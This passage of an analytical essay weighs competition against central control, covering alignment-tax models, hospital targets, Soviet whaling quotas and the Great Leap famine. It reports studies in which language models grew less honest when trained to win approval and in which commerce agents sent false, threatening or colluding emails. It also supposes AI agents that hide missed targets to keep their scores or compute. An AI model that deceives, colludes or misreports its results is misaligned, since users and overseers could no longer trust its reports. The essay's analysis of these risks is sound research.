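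In a later discussion of gradual disempowerment, one participant estimated that feeding everyone would cost about 1% of today's GDP. Another replied that food is a minimal standard, and that letting everyone live as comfortably as they do now would cost closer to 100% of today's GDP, though a much smaller share of a larger economy. Both could be right. If so, the danger is greatest early on, before the economy has grown enough that supporting everyone takes only a small share of it.

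### The early advantage

Critch's reply to Christiano was also about this early period. He agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but thought organizations that ignored human values could pull ahead quickly while AI was transforming the economy. Other organizations that wanted influence would then copy the leaders or invest in them.

Copying can explain how a lead spreads but not where it came from, which is what Christiano had asked about Critch's two cultures. A participant in the later discussion illustrated one possible source with a company that spends $10,000 a month on one human worker and five AI workers, while its rival spends the same amount on ten AI workers. If the workers are equally good, the rival gets two thirds more work for its money, and investors will prefer it. This gap is much larger than the one between saving 95% and saving 99%.

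But Christiano's savers earn their money in the same way and differ only in how they spend it, whereas the company with human staff differs from its rival in how it earns money. The rival's owners could dismiss everyone, make more profit and pay the former workers a generous pension, but the pension wouldn't replace being needed at work for those who valued that. Competition leaves room for values that people can pay for out of the proceeds, such as food, housing and medical care, but much less room for values that depend on how the work gets done.

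### Paying once or paying forever

Alignment researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the disadvantages of using an AI that serves its owner well instead of one that doesn't. These might include months of testing, slower decisions or weaker performance. If the tax is large, Christiano's arithmetic about values that require little sacrifice doesn't apply, as he acknowledged. How often developers face the tax also matters.

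The participant who had estimated the cost of food worked through a case with two AI companies. Company A doesn't mind if its AI systems end up with all the power, while company B wants its people to stay in control. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and whichever company finishes first takes everything.

If developers already know how to align AI, B's systems can seek power as effectively as A's while devoting a tiny fraction of their resources to people, so B wins almost half the time. If nobody knows how, B stops for a month to work on the problem and has a 50% chance of solving it. To win, B now needs a lead of more than a month, which it has one time in three, so its chance of winning with an aligned AI is one in six.

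Removing company A would raise that chance from one in six to one in two, and so would solving alignment beforehand. This matches Shah's expectation that fixing either problem would help a great deal. But without A, B could also spend a year on alignment instead of a month.

The participant thought he and his opponent mainly disagreed about whether B would incur this tax once, as he expected, or repeatedly. If B has to stop for a month with each new generation of AI, it needs a lead of more than two months to get through two generations, and it has a lead that long one time in six. It can never get through three. The participant hoped that one good month might produce AI systems that actively tried to align themselves and their successors better, so that later generations would need little extra work.

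Nobody knows whether that would happen. If each check takes more labor as AI becomes more capable, the tax recurs and may grow. Careful developers would then fall further behind their rivals with every generation, and a single actor's freedom to wait would be very valuable. If the tax is a single month's delay, a modest agreement between rivals might cover it.

### Competing for talent

Estimates like these guess at the effect of competition from outside, but some economic models include competition as a variable, which lets us compare a single employer with a crowded market. In *Bonus Culture*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) study employers who want two kinds of work but can measure only one, and find that competition for talented workers can waste more than a single employer would.

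Workers in the model divide their effort between measured output, such as sales, and work that is hard to measure, such as teamwork and long-term investment. Employers can pay a bonus only for measured output. Workers do the unmeasured work because they care about it, and effort on one task makes the other more tiring. A larger bonus therefore produces more sales and less teamwork. Some workers are more talented than others, but employers can't tell which.

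A single employer worries that talented workers will pose as less talented ones and collect the same pay for less effort. To discourage this, it offers less talented workers a bonus that is too small. Competing employers instead want to attract talented workers without attracting everyone else, so they offer a very large bonus, which appeals only to people who expect to produce a lot. Talented workers end up with a bonus that is too large, and their employers lose teamwork they would have liked to keep.

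In a made-up example, a unit of measured or unmeasured work is worth 2 to the employer, and workers value a unit of unmeasured work at 1 for its own sake. A fifth of workers are talented, meaning they produce one more unit of measured output for the same effort.

| | Bonus per unit of output | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for workers and employers together | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
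| Less talented workers, single employer | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Talented workers, perfect competition | 1.69 | 1.58 | 0.21 |

Competition cuts the talented workers' unmeasured effort by more than two thirds. The single employer gets slightly too much unmeasured effort from less talented workers, but only because it saves money on bonuses. It doesn't value teamwork any more than the competing employers do.

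Bénabou and Tirole also work out when competition does more harm than a single employer. With simple costs of effort, the condition is:

q/2 + √q < (γ / (1 − γ²)) × (A / Δ)

Here *q* is the number of talented workers for each less talented one, and γ measures how much working on one task makes the other more tiring. *A* is what unmeasured work is worth to the employer, and Δ is the gap in talent. In the example, γ is 0.5, so the left side is about 0.63 and the right side is 1.33. Competition wastes more than three times as much as the single employer. If *A* were only 0.5, the right side would fall to 0.33, and the single employer would do more harm.

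Between these extremes, total welfare rises and then falls as competition increases. It peaks where employers compete enough to pay reasonable bonuses but not enough to push them too high. In the basic model, a cap on bonuses also achieves the best result under perfect competition. But if employers can get around the cap with perks that cost more than they are worth to workers, the cap may make things worse.

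This supports part of the case against competition, because the employers in the model know that teamwork matters but rivalry stops them from acting on it. A world state could still recreate the problem if its departments had to bid against each other for staff.

### Competing for attention

Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, get a similarly mixed result for platforms that earn advertising revenue from the time users spend on them. In their model, each platform chooses how addictive to make its service. A more addictive service is less worth joining, but people who join want to spend more time on it. Users foresee this and can refuse to join.

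If people have little time to spare, a monopolist gets all of it with a service that isn't addictive, so it would gain nothing by making the service worse. Two platforms have to share that time, and both become more addictive to take some from each other. But if people have plenty of time, a monopolist makes its service more addictive until joining is barely worthwhile. A competing platform can't go as far, because users could leave it and still have the other one.

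Solving the example that Ichihashi and Kim use for their graphs shows both cases. The units are arbitrary.

| Time available | Addictiveness, monopoly | Addictiveness, two platforms | Benefit to user, monopoly | Benefit to user, two platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.07 |

The monopolist's good behavior in the first row depends on the assumption that it picks the version users like best when several versions of its service are equally profitable. It already has all of the user's time, so it would earn the same with a somewhat more addictive service. If it picked the version worst for users instead, competition would help them even when time was scarce. Ichihashi and Kim don't need this assumption if making a service addictive costs money, because the monopolist then has a financial reason not to do it.

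If that cost is high enough, competition makes services more addictive however much time people have. The platforms would then earn more if they all agreed to limit addictiveness, so the result is a coordination failure that also harms users. Without such a cost, the worst case may be a monopolist with plenty of attention to capture. Attention is a poor proxy for what users want in every version of the model, but competition can either increase or reduce how much companies exploit it.

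### Emissions tests with more and fewer rivals

Vehicle emissions tests can be used to check such models against real behavior. New York State licenses private garages to carry out the tests and fixes the price, so a garage can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail, but not by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010 and found that failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the next year. Losing that customer matters to the garage because repairs bring in much more than the test fee.

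Each additional station within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, was associated with a pass rate 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points higher. Because only 7% of cars failed, that increase amounts to passing about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The first nearby rival had roughly three times that effect. Bennett and colleagues controlled for mileage, neighborhood, and each car's age, make and model.

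The best evidence of cheating comes from a rule that was looser for older cars. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets several indicators that take a while to become ready again. The state allowed two unready indicators on cars from 2000 or earlier and only one on newer cars, so the trick was easier with older cars. An extra rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer ones. Honest differences between neighborhoods probably would not follow that rule so closely.

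Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as a city's or a university's. These stations had no customers to lose, and their pass rates fell by about 0.8 points with each additional neighboring station. Competition can't explain a fall that large, so these stations probably differed from the others in ways the study didn't capture. They are useful but imperfect evidence about what happens without rivals.

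The study compares more competition with less, rather than with none, because a station with no rival within two blocks may still lose customers to a rival half a mile away. One more nearby rival can also account for only a small part of the total cheating. Earlier studies, mostly of an older kind of test, estimated that stations fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed.

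The evidence from carmakers is mixed. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes an analysis of emissions on the road, where cars can't detect a laboratory test and lower their emissions to pass it. In its models, fiercer competition was associated with more cheating. But the European Commission accused BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen of working together to limit their diesel emission controls. The controls needed a tank of fluid that took up trunk space, and the companies coordinated on small tanks, which meant more pollution. They had stopped competing on this one feature, but used that freedom to save trunk space rather than reduce pollution.

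### Language models that learn to win

The experiment that people most often connect with this argument is El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which takes its name from Alexander's essay. They trained two small language models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and told them to stay faithful to a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article. For each source text, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers chose the one they preferred. They then trained the model to write more like the winner, and in some runs also to predict the readers' comments.

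The trained models won over more readers, but they usually became less honest. The share of one model's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. The share of the other model's posts that contained invented figures rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. One of those posts changed a death toll from 78 to 80. Real people also preferred the trained model's sales pitches in 56% of 925 choices, so the gain in persuasiveness wasn't limited to simulated readers.

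Most of these problems started out rare and stayed rare, and they didn't increase in every case. Invented figures in the first model's posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, income and similar facts, misleading pitches and populist language still increased on average. Invented figures in campaign statements didn't change overall, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

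The experiment didn't compare conditions with and without a rival, and arguably it included no rival at all. Both versions came from the same model, and its instructions never mentioned a competitor. A monopolist would be doing the same thing if it wrote two advertisements, tested them on customers and kept the more popular one. The results therefore show what can happen when developers optimize a model for approval, but not whether competition made the outcome worse. Competition may still be the reason a company runs such tests.

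Researchers could separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of seeking customers' approval by giving two copies of the same model equal amounts of training in different markets. One copy's customers would choose between its pitch and a rival's, while the other's would choose between buying from it and buying nothing. The researchers would then check both sets of pitches for false claims. If the copy without a rival made just as many, seeking approval would be enough to explain them. If it made fewer, rivalry would explain the difference.

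### Agents with real competitors

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) puts AI agents in direct competition, but still doesn't make this comparison. In its simulation, agents based on 13 leading models ran competing vending machine businesses for a year. Their instructions were to make a profit and didn't mention honesty. Across 20 simulated years, 12.6% of the 2,583 emails the agents sent each other contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to collude.

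Some details fit the idea that rivalry spreads bad behavior. An agent that had recently received such an email from another agent had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. Agents short of stock also had higher odds of sending one. If competitive pressure were driving the emails, we might also expect them to be linked to falling revenue. The researchers found no clear link, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

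Much of the dishonesty may also have been carelessness. About 65% of the bad emails contained false factual claims, and agents rarely checked their facts immediately before writing. Li and colleagues had summaries of the agent's reasoning for some of the bad emails, and only 15% of those summaries clearly stated a bad intention. The true figure could be higher, because the summaries can miss intentions. A careless agent might make many of the same mistakes even without competitors.

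About a fifth of the bad emails involved collusion, such as a proposal that everyone charge $3 for water. These agents were trying to escape competition at their customers' expense, and a monopolist could set the higher price without colluding.

Li and colleagues compare models running a business alone with the same models among rivals, but only on profit. An agent running a business alone has no rivals to send dishonest emails to, so a fair comparison of honesty would have to use something agents do in both settings, such as writing to suppliers.

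*Evolving Deception* (2026) examines AI agents that bid against each other. Most of them deceived before they had learned anything from earlier rounds, even when nobody had told them they could. Explicit permission made their bids more deceptive but didn't help them win, so competition can't have forced the extra deception. The agents seem to have acquired a habit of deception in their original training, and a lone developer could give its models the same habit.

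## What targets did in institutions with and without rivals

None of those experiments tests the same agents first in a crowded market and then with a monopoly. The history of English hospitals comes closer, because governments rewrote the rules three times between 1991 and 2006. The National Health Service (NHS) paid for nearly all hospital care out of taxes throughout, but the rules differed in whether hospitals had rivals and in what they had to do to prosper.

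| Period | Did hospitals compete? | What brought rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 to 1997 | Yes, for contracts with local health authorities | Low prices and short waits |
| 2001 to 2005 | Very little | Meeting central government's targets, above all for waiting times |
| From 2006 | Yes, for individual patients | Attracting patients at a price the government fixed |

### Competing on price

In 1991 a Conservative government set up an "internal market." Local health authorities received money to buy care for their residents, and hospitals competed for the contracts. The buyers could compare prices and waiting times, but they knew very little about how well each hospital treated its patients.

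In *Competition and quality* (2008), Propper, Burgess and Gossage studied how competition between hospitals affected care that buyers couldn't see, using deaths after heart attacks as their measure. Deaths are hard to hide, and because ambulances take heart attack patients to the nearest hospital, a hospital can't improve its figures by attracting healthier ones. They found that competition shortened waits but raised the death rate, and concluded that hospitals with rivals had cut back on quality that nobody was measuring.

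Hospitals with many neighbors are mostly in cities, but the timing makes it less likely that this is just a difference between city and country. An earlier version of the study, Propper, Burgess and Gossage's *Competition and Quality* (2003), measured competition by the number of hospitals within 30 minutes' drive and followed death rates from 1991 to 1999. Ministers promoted competition until 1995, played it down for two years and then discouraged it. The gap in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995. A permanent difference between city and country wouldn't follow policy like that. Over the whole period, the extra deaths more than cancelled out the effect of better technology.

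This is close to what we would expect from Alexander's fish farm example. A hospital that paid to keep its heart unit fully staffed won no contracts by doing so.

But hospitals may have moved effort from emergencies, where patients arrive whatever a hospital does, to planned operations, where buyers had a choice. Propper and colleagues acknowledge that overall quality could then have risen. Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, also describe a near-consensus that the market never gave hospitals strong financial reasons to change. If that's right, either weak incentives were enough to do serious damage or something else contributed to the deaths.

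### Targets without a market

Labour won the 1997 election and turned against competition between hospitals. From 2001 the Department of Health gave NHS organizations in England a star rating, a single score based on about 50 kinds of targets. The most important were for waiting times. Hospitals had to ensure that nobody waited more than 18 months for admission by March 2001, and the limit fell in steps to six months by the end of 2005. Managers who missed their targets could lose their jobs, and those who met them got more freedom. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this system "targets and terror" and compare it to Soviet planning.

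The reported figures improved substantially. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. Before the ratings, some ambulance services reached only 40% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. After 75% became a key target, the worst service reached nearly 70%.

Some of this improvement was false. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. Some of the records showed a suspicious spike at eight minutes, where accurate records would have shown a gradual decline. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others moved trolleys into hallways and classified them as beds. For 2004–05, hospitals reported meeting the four-hour target for 96% of emergency patients, but only 77% of patients in a survey said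 it had been met for them.

The worst case was an eye department that met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. The department was trying to satisfy superiors who judged its managers on the target, not to beat another hospital.

In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organizations gamed their targets. Bevan and Hood couldn't tell how much of the overall improvement was real, because nobody audited the data systematically. They suggest that a suspicious reader might conclude that ministers preferred not to check.

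Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, examined whether the targets had done harm on average. Scotland had the same kind of health service but took control of its health policy in 1999 and chose not to copy the English regime. For each outcome, the researchers subtracted the change in Scotland from the change in England over the same years.

| Outcome | Change in England relative to Scotland |
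|---|---|
| Average wait for a planned admission | 13 days shorter |
| Wait that 90% of patients stayed below | 55 days shorter |
| Planned admissions from the waiting list | 11% more |
| Emergency admissions and length of stay | No clear change |
| Deaths within 30 days, all admissions | 0.33 percentage points lower (average 1.7%) |
| Deaths within 30 days, heart attacks | 2.1 percentage points lower (average 15.8%) |

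Part of the gap in waiting times arose because waits grew longer in Scotland, so the estimate assumes that they would also have grown in England without the targets. Similar trends in Wales and Northern Ireland make this assumption more plausible.

The last three rows should surprise anyone who expects managers to neglect whatever has no target. But heart attack patients don't join a waiting list, so something other than shorter lists probably saved them, and it could also have hidden some harm from the targets. Propper and colleagues therefore also compared English hospitals with each other. Hospitals with more patients about to exceed the limit admitted more people, and their death rates were no higher. Each extra percentage point of patients at risk of breaching the limit also led to about 2% more temporary suspensions from the list and 2.7% more removals.

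Neither comparison could have detected what happened at the eye department, because blindness doesn't raise a hospital's death rate. The measures also covered only people treated in hospitals, and some of those removed from the lists may never have been treated. The researchers admit that their measures were crude.

Still, the two studies are compatible. Managers with hardly any rivals gamed their targets, sometimes with terrible results, but the gaming doesn't seem to have been common or harmful enough to outweigh the targets' benefits on average. It helped that waiting time was a fairly good proxy, because patients dislike the wait itself, while people want high test scores only for what they represent.

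Even so, official waiting times could mislead. In *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) found that England did better than Scotland on both published and unpublished data, but the comparison differed between the two. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study that found that from 2006 to 2009 official waits fell drastically, but the total time patients waited in hospital care didn't. Patients with short official waits had spent longer in a "work-up" period before the hospital put them on the list. Hospitals were competing again by then, so targets may not have been the only cause.

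Bevan and Hood recommend keeping some details of the monitoring unpredictable, auditing the data, and inspecting sites in person. But when they wrote, the English system was moving toward self-assessment and fewer site visits.

### Competing on quality

In 2006 the government brought competition back, but this time it fixed the price of each treatment, so a hospital couldn't win patients by charging less. People who needed planned care could choose between five hospitals, and the one they chose was paid for treating them.

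*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. The new rules covered all of them, but a hospital with no neighbors faced little competition, so the researchers tested whether deaths fell more where patients had more choice. They measured choice with a concentration index, the sum of the squares of the hospitals' shares of local patients. The index is 1 if one hospital treats everyone, 0.5 if two split the patients equally, and 0.25 if four do. Because an excellent hospital draws patients from its neighbors and so changes the index, the researchers used the shares they would expect from distance and other facts unrelated to quality.

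They found that a 10% fall in the index cut the death rate from heart attacks by 2.46%. The rate averaged 13.2%, so this is about one death fewer for every 300 patients, or roughly one a year at an average hospital. Deaths from all causes fell too, though by less. Patients went home slightly sooner, and hospitals didn't spend measurably more. The researchers found no effect when they ran the same test on 2001 and 2003, before the reforms, so the more and less competitive areas don't seem to have been diverging already.

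In the version published in a journal in 2013, heart attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016). Cooper and colleagues, using a different method, also found that deaths fell faster in more competitive areas.

Competition between hospitals in the same health service seems to have raised heart attack deaths in the 1990s and lowered them after 2006. The most obvious explanation is the change in how prices were set. If hospitals can undercut each other and buyers can't see quality, a hospital can win a contract by saving money on care that nobody checks. If the price is fixed, it has to attract patients in some other way, such as by providing better care. But patients also had more information after 2006, and successful hospitals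 had more freedom to keep their surpluses. These studies can't separate the effect of fixed prices from those of the other changes.

Researchers also didn't understand why heart attack patients benefited when hospitals were competing for planned operations, as Mordoh (2011) points out in *Critical Review of the Quality and Competition Measures and Indentification Strategies*. Better management may explain this. Cooper and colleagues cite a study in which hospitals with more competition were better managed, and better-managed hospitals had fewer heart attack deaths. Mordoh also reports a debate over whether heart attack deaths are a good guide to a hospital's overall quality. For example, Gaynor and colleagues found no effect on infections with the superbug MRSA or on waiting times. Bevan and Skellern, who reviewed both periods of competition, questioned whether the evidence supported extending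 competition further.

The researchers also relied on a proxy, heart attack deaths, but hospitals had much less to gain by manipulating it than by manipulating the waiting times that ministers targeted.

### Soviet targets

Soviet enterprises faced much less market competition than the NHS. Planners told each enterprise how much to produce, and its customers usually couldn't buy from anyone else. The planners had to state the target in some unit, and the choice of unit affected what the enterprise made. In *An Economic History of the USSR*, the economist Alec Nove describes steel sheet and chandeliers that were too heavy because their targets were set in tons. Furniture makers with targets in roubles preferred to make large, expensive sofas.

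A factory with competitors would have lost its customers to one that made lighter chandeliers. In this case the lack of rivals probably made the bad proxy more harmful, because customers who knew the chandeliers were too heavy couldn't buy from anyone else.

Planners also tended to base each year's target on the previous year's output. A manager who greatly exceeded the plan could expect a much harder one next time, so managers did better to beat the target by 5% and hide any further capacity. Bevan and Hood call this a ratchet effect. It left planners with false information about what their own factories could do. Officials who might have exposed the deception often helped with it, because their own superiors judged them by the same figures. In *Gaming in targetworld*, Hood (2006) found that the classic kinds of Soviet gaming also appeared in Britain under Labour's targets.

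The Soviet system did produce some of what its leaders wanted. Bevan and Hood credit it with industrializing a backward economy and rebuilding it after the Second World War. Output targets probably do least harm when a country is so short of steel that even badly made steel is useful.

### The whaling fleets

Soviet whalers worked under such a target for several decades. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell reconstructed the industry's history in *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (2011), using interviews with former whalers and biologists and previously unavailable reports in Russian. The state began with one factory ship in 1933 and had seven fleets by 1963. The fleets' annual plans set targets for gross output, mainly the weight of whales caught. Crews earned bonuses and honors only if they met or exceeded the plan, and planners often raised the next year's target to match the latest catch.

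A made-up example shows why this is dangerous. Suppose there are 10,000 whales, their numbers grow by 5% a year, and a fleet catches 500 a year. The fleet could do this forever. But if each year's target is the previous year's catch, and the fleet always beats it by 5%, the catch also grows by 5% a year. After ten years there are still about 8,500 whales, and the fleet has beaten every target. After 20 years about 1,260 are left, and the next catch, the largest yet, kills them all.

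The Soviet whaling plan gave crews full credit for a carcass even if it was rotten or they used very little of it. Crews often stripped off the blubber and threw the rest back into the sea. A large factory ship could process 100 humpback whales in a day this way.

Many of these whales belonged to protected species or came from closed areas, so the Soviet Union sent false figures to the international bureau that collected whaling statistics. Over 40 years in the Antarctic, it killed at least 338,336 whales but reported only 185,778. Ivashchenko and colleagues estimate that it killed about 180,000 whales illegally worldwide, and several whale populations collapsed.

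Soviet officials had better information than the rest of the world, because they kept the true figures for research and administration. Hayek's problem of gathering scattered knowledge therefore can't explain why they didn't stop. Scientists warned that the whales were running out, and the planners largely ignored them. The inspectors on board mostly helped the fleets meet their targets. In *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century*, the journalist Charles Homans (2013) recounts that a fisheries minister, warned that future generations would have no whales, replied that those generations couldn't remove him from his job.

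The Soviet Union did have some foreign rivals. Japan and Norway hunted in the same oceans, so another country might have caught a whale that the Soviet fleet spared. This rivalry could help explain why the Soviet Union caught too many whales, but not why it wasted so much of each one, because a country trying to get the most out of the competition would have used the meat.

### Whether such a state is a single actor

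The minister's answer suggests that the Soviet state wasn't a single actor in the sense that matters here. Someone who owned all the fleets and expected to live for centuries would have wanted to leave enough whales to breed. The state contained thousands of people who each had to satisfy a superior every year. None would have gained by saving whales for a successor to catch.

Competition for promotion can make this much worse. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to transform the Chinese economy within a few years. Provincial leaders greatly exaggerated their harvests, and the state collected grain based on their reports. Suppose a village grows 100 tons and the state takes 30% of the reported harvest. If officials report 100 tons, the village keeps 70. If they report 150, the state takes 45 and the village keeps 55, which may be too little to live on. Tens of millions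 of people died in the famine that followed.

All the provinces had the same national leadership, but some took far more grain than others. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) argue that provincial leaders' careers explain part of the difference. Some of these leaders were full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee, while others were alternate members. Promotion from alternate to full membership brought much greater power and privileges. Full members had less to strive for, because the next step was the Politburo, which very few people reached. If ambition drove the excess, provinces led by alternate members should have taken more grain.

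Kung and Chen found that excessive procurement was about 3% higher in provinces under alternate members, which corresponded to about 1.1 additional deaths for every 1,000 people. In a province of 30 million, that would be about 33,000 deaths. A leader's rank accounted for roughly 17% of the excess death rate.

The party didn't assign leaders to provinces at random, so other differences between the two groups may have contributed. Most of the excess deaths also had causes other than leaders' rank, and the largest was presumably the campaign itself, which the national leadership launched. But the comparison is useful because it holds the national government constant. Even under a single ruling party, officials who wanted to rise had a reason to outdo each other at their people's expense.

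This is more like the fish farms than like one owner with one machine. An official who took less grain would have fed more people but looked less loyal than his colleagues. Unlike the fish farmers, the officials had a superior, Mao, who had set up the contest and could have changed it by promoting people for keeping their provinces fed. Instead, when the defense minister Peng Dehuai criticized the campaign in 1959, Mao dismissed him, and other officials learned that they could lose their posts for reporting bad news.

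So internal rivalry is, in principle, easier to end than rivalry between states, because someone has the authority to end it. This doesn't help if that person also wants to hear good numbers.

The English hospitals had a milder version of this problem. Most of their targets were fixed limits, so one hospital's success didn't require another to fail. Managers still had careers to protect, but they had less reason to outdo each other than China's alternate members did. This may partly explain why the average harm was hard to find. A central government that must use targets could therefore reduce internal rivalry by rewarding everyone who does well enough, not only whoever comes first.

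### When AI agents would have the same problem

Selecting AI agents by their scores can make them behave like people who want a promotion, even if no agent is trying to get ahead. Suppose a government with no rival has 1,000 AI agents running its hospitals. Every year it deletes the 100 with the lowest scores and replaces them with copies of the 100 with the highest. Ten of the original agents have a habit of hiding missed targets, which always puts them at the top. Their number grows to 20 after a year and 160 after four years, and by the eighth year they are in the majority.

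Budgets could have a similar effect. If agents receive computing power according to their results, an agent that reports a failure will have less of it to pursue its goals. It then has a reason to hide the failure, even if it cares only about patients.

A group of agents could avoid this if they all had the same goal and none depended on its own score. An agent with spare capacity would have no reason to hide it from the planner, because a more accurate plan would serve their shared goal, and the ratchet effect would disappear. Such a group would be much closer to a single actor than any government has been.

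Whether two copies of the same model become rivals can depend on how their goal is worded. If a developer tells each copy to raise its own hospital's rating, they have different goals, and they could compete for the best nurses or send each other their most difficult patients. If the developer tells both to improve the health of everyone in the region, they have no reason to do either.

But a shared goal only removes the rivalry, and the goal itself may still be a bad proxy. Agents that all wanted to maximize the weight of whales caught would share accurate maps and report every catch to headquarters, so the whales might disappear sooner.

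In 2000 a London hospital twice reported its own bad results in heart and lung transplants and suspended the program itself. Bevan and Hood call such organizations "saints" because they care enough about the service to reveal their own failures. A state staffed by people will usually contain a few, but agents that cared only about a common score would reveal a failure only if doing so raised the score.

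### From institutions to machines

These histories can lead us to overestimate or underestimate the harm from AI that optimizes what is easy to measure. The English targets applied to doctors and nurses who cared about their patients and had professional standards to uphold, so they had reasons to limit the damage even when their managers focused on meeting the targets. An AI system trained to maximize the score might have no such reasons.

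On the other hand, a developer can test an AI in ways that no ministry can test its staff. It can run the same agent through the same situation a thousand times, with and without an inspector present, and see whether the agent's reports change. Soviet planners could never find out what a factory manager would have reported if his bonus hadn't depended on the report.

Historians write about the Great Leap and Soviet whaling because they were disasters, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often centralized systems fail. The hospital studies are a better guide to ordinary results, but they concern modest changes in incentives within a wealthy democracy. There, a parliamentary committee published the evidence about the eye patients, and voters could remove the ministers responsible for the targets.

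All three states also had foreign rivals, which might have made them more reckless but also limited how long they could keep failing. Russian scientists released the true Soviet whaling figures in the 1990s, after the state that had concealed them collapsed. A lasting world government could have kept them secret.
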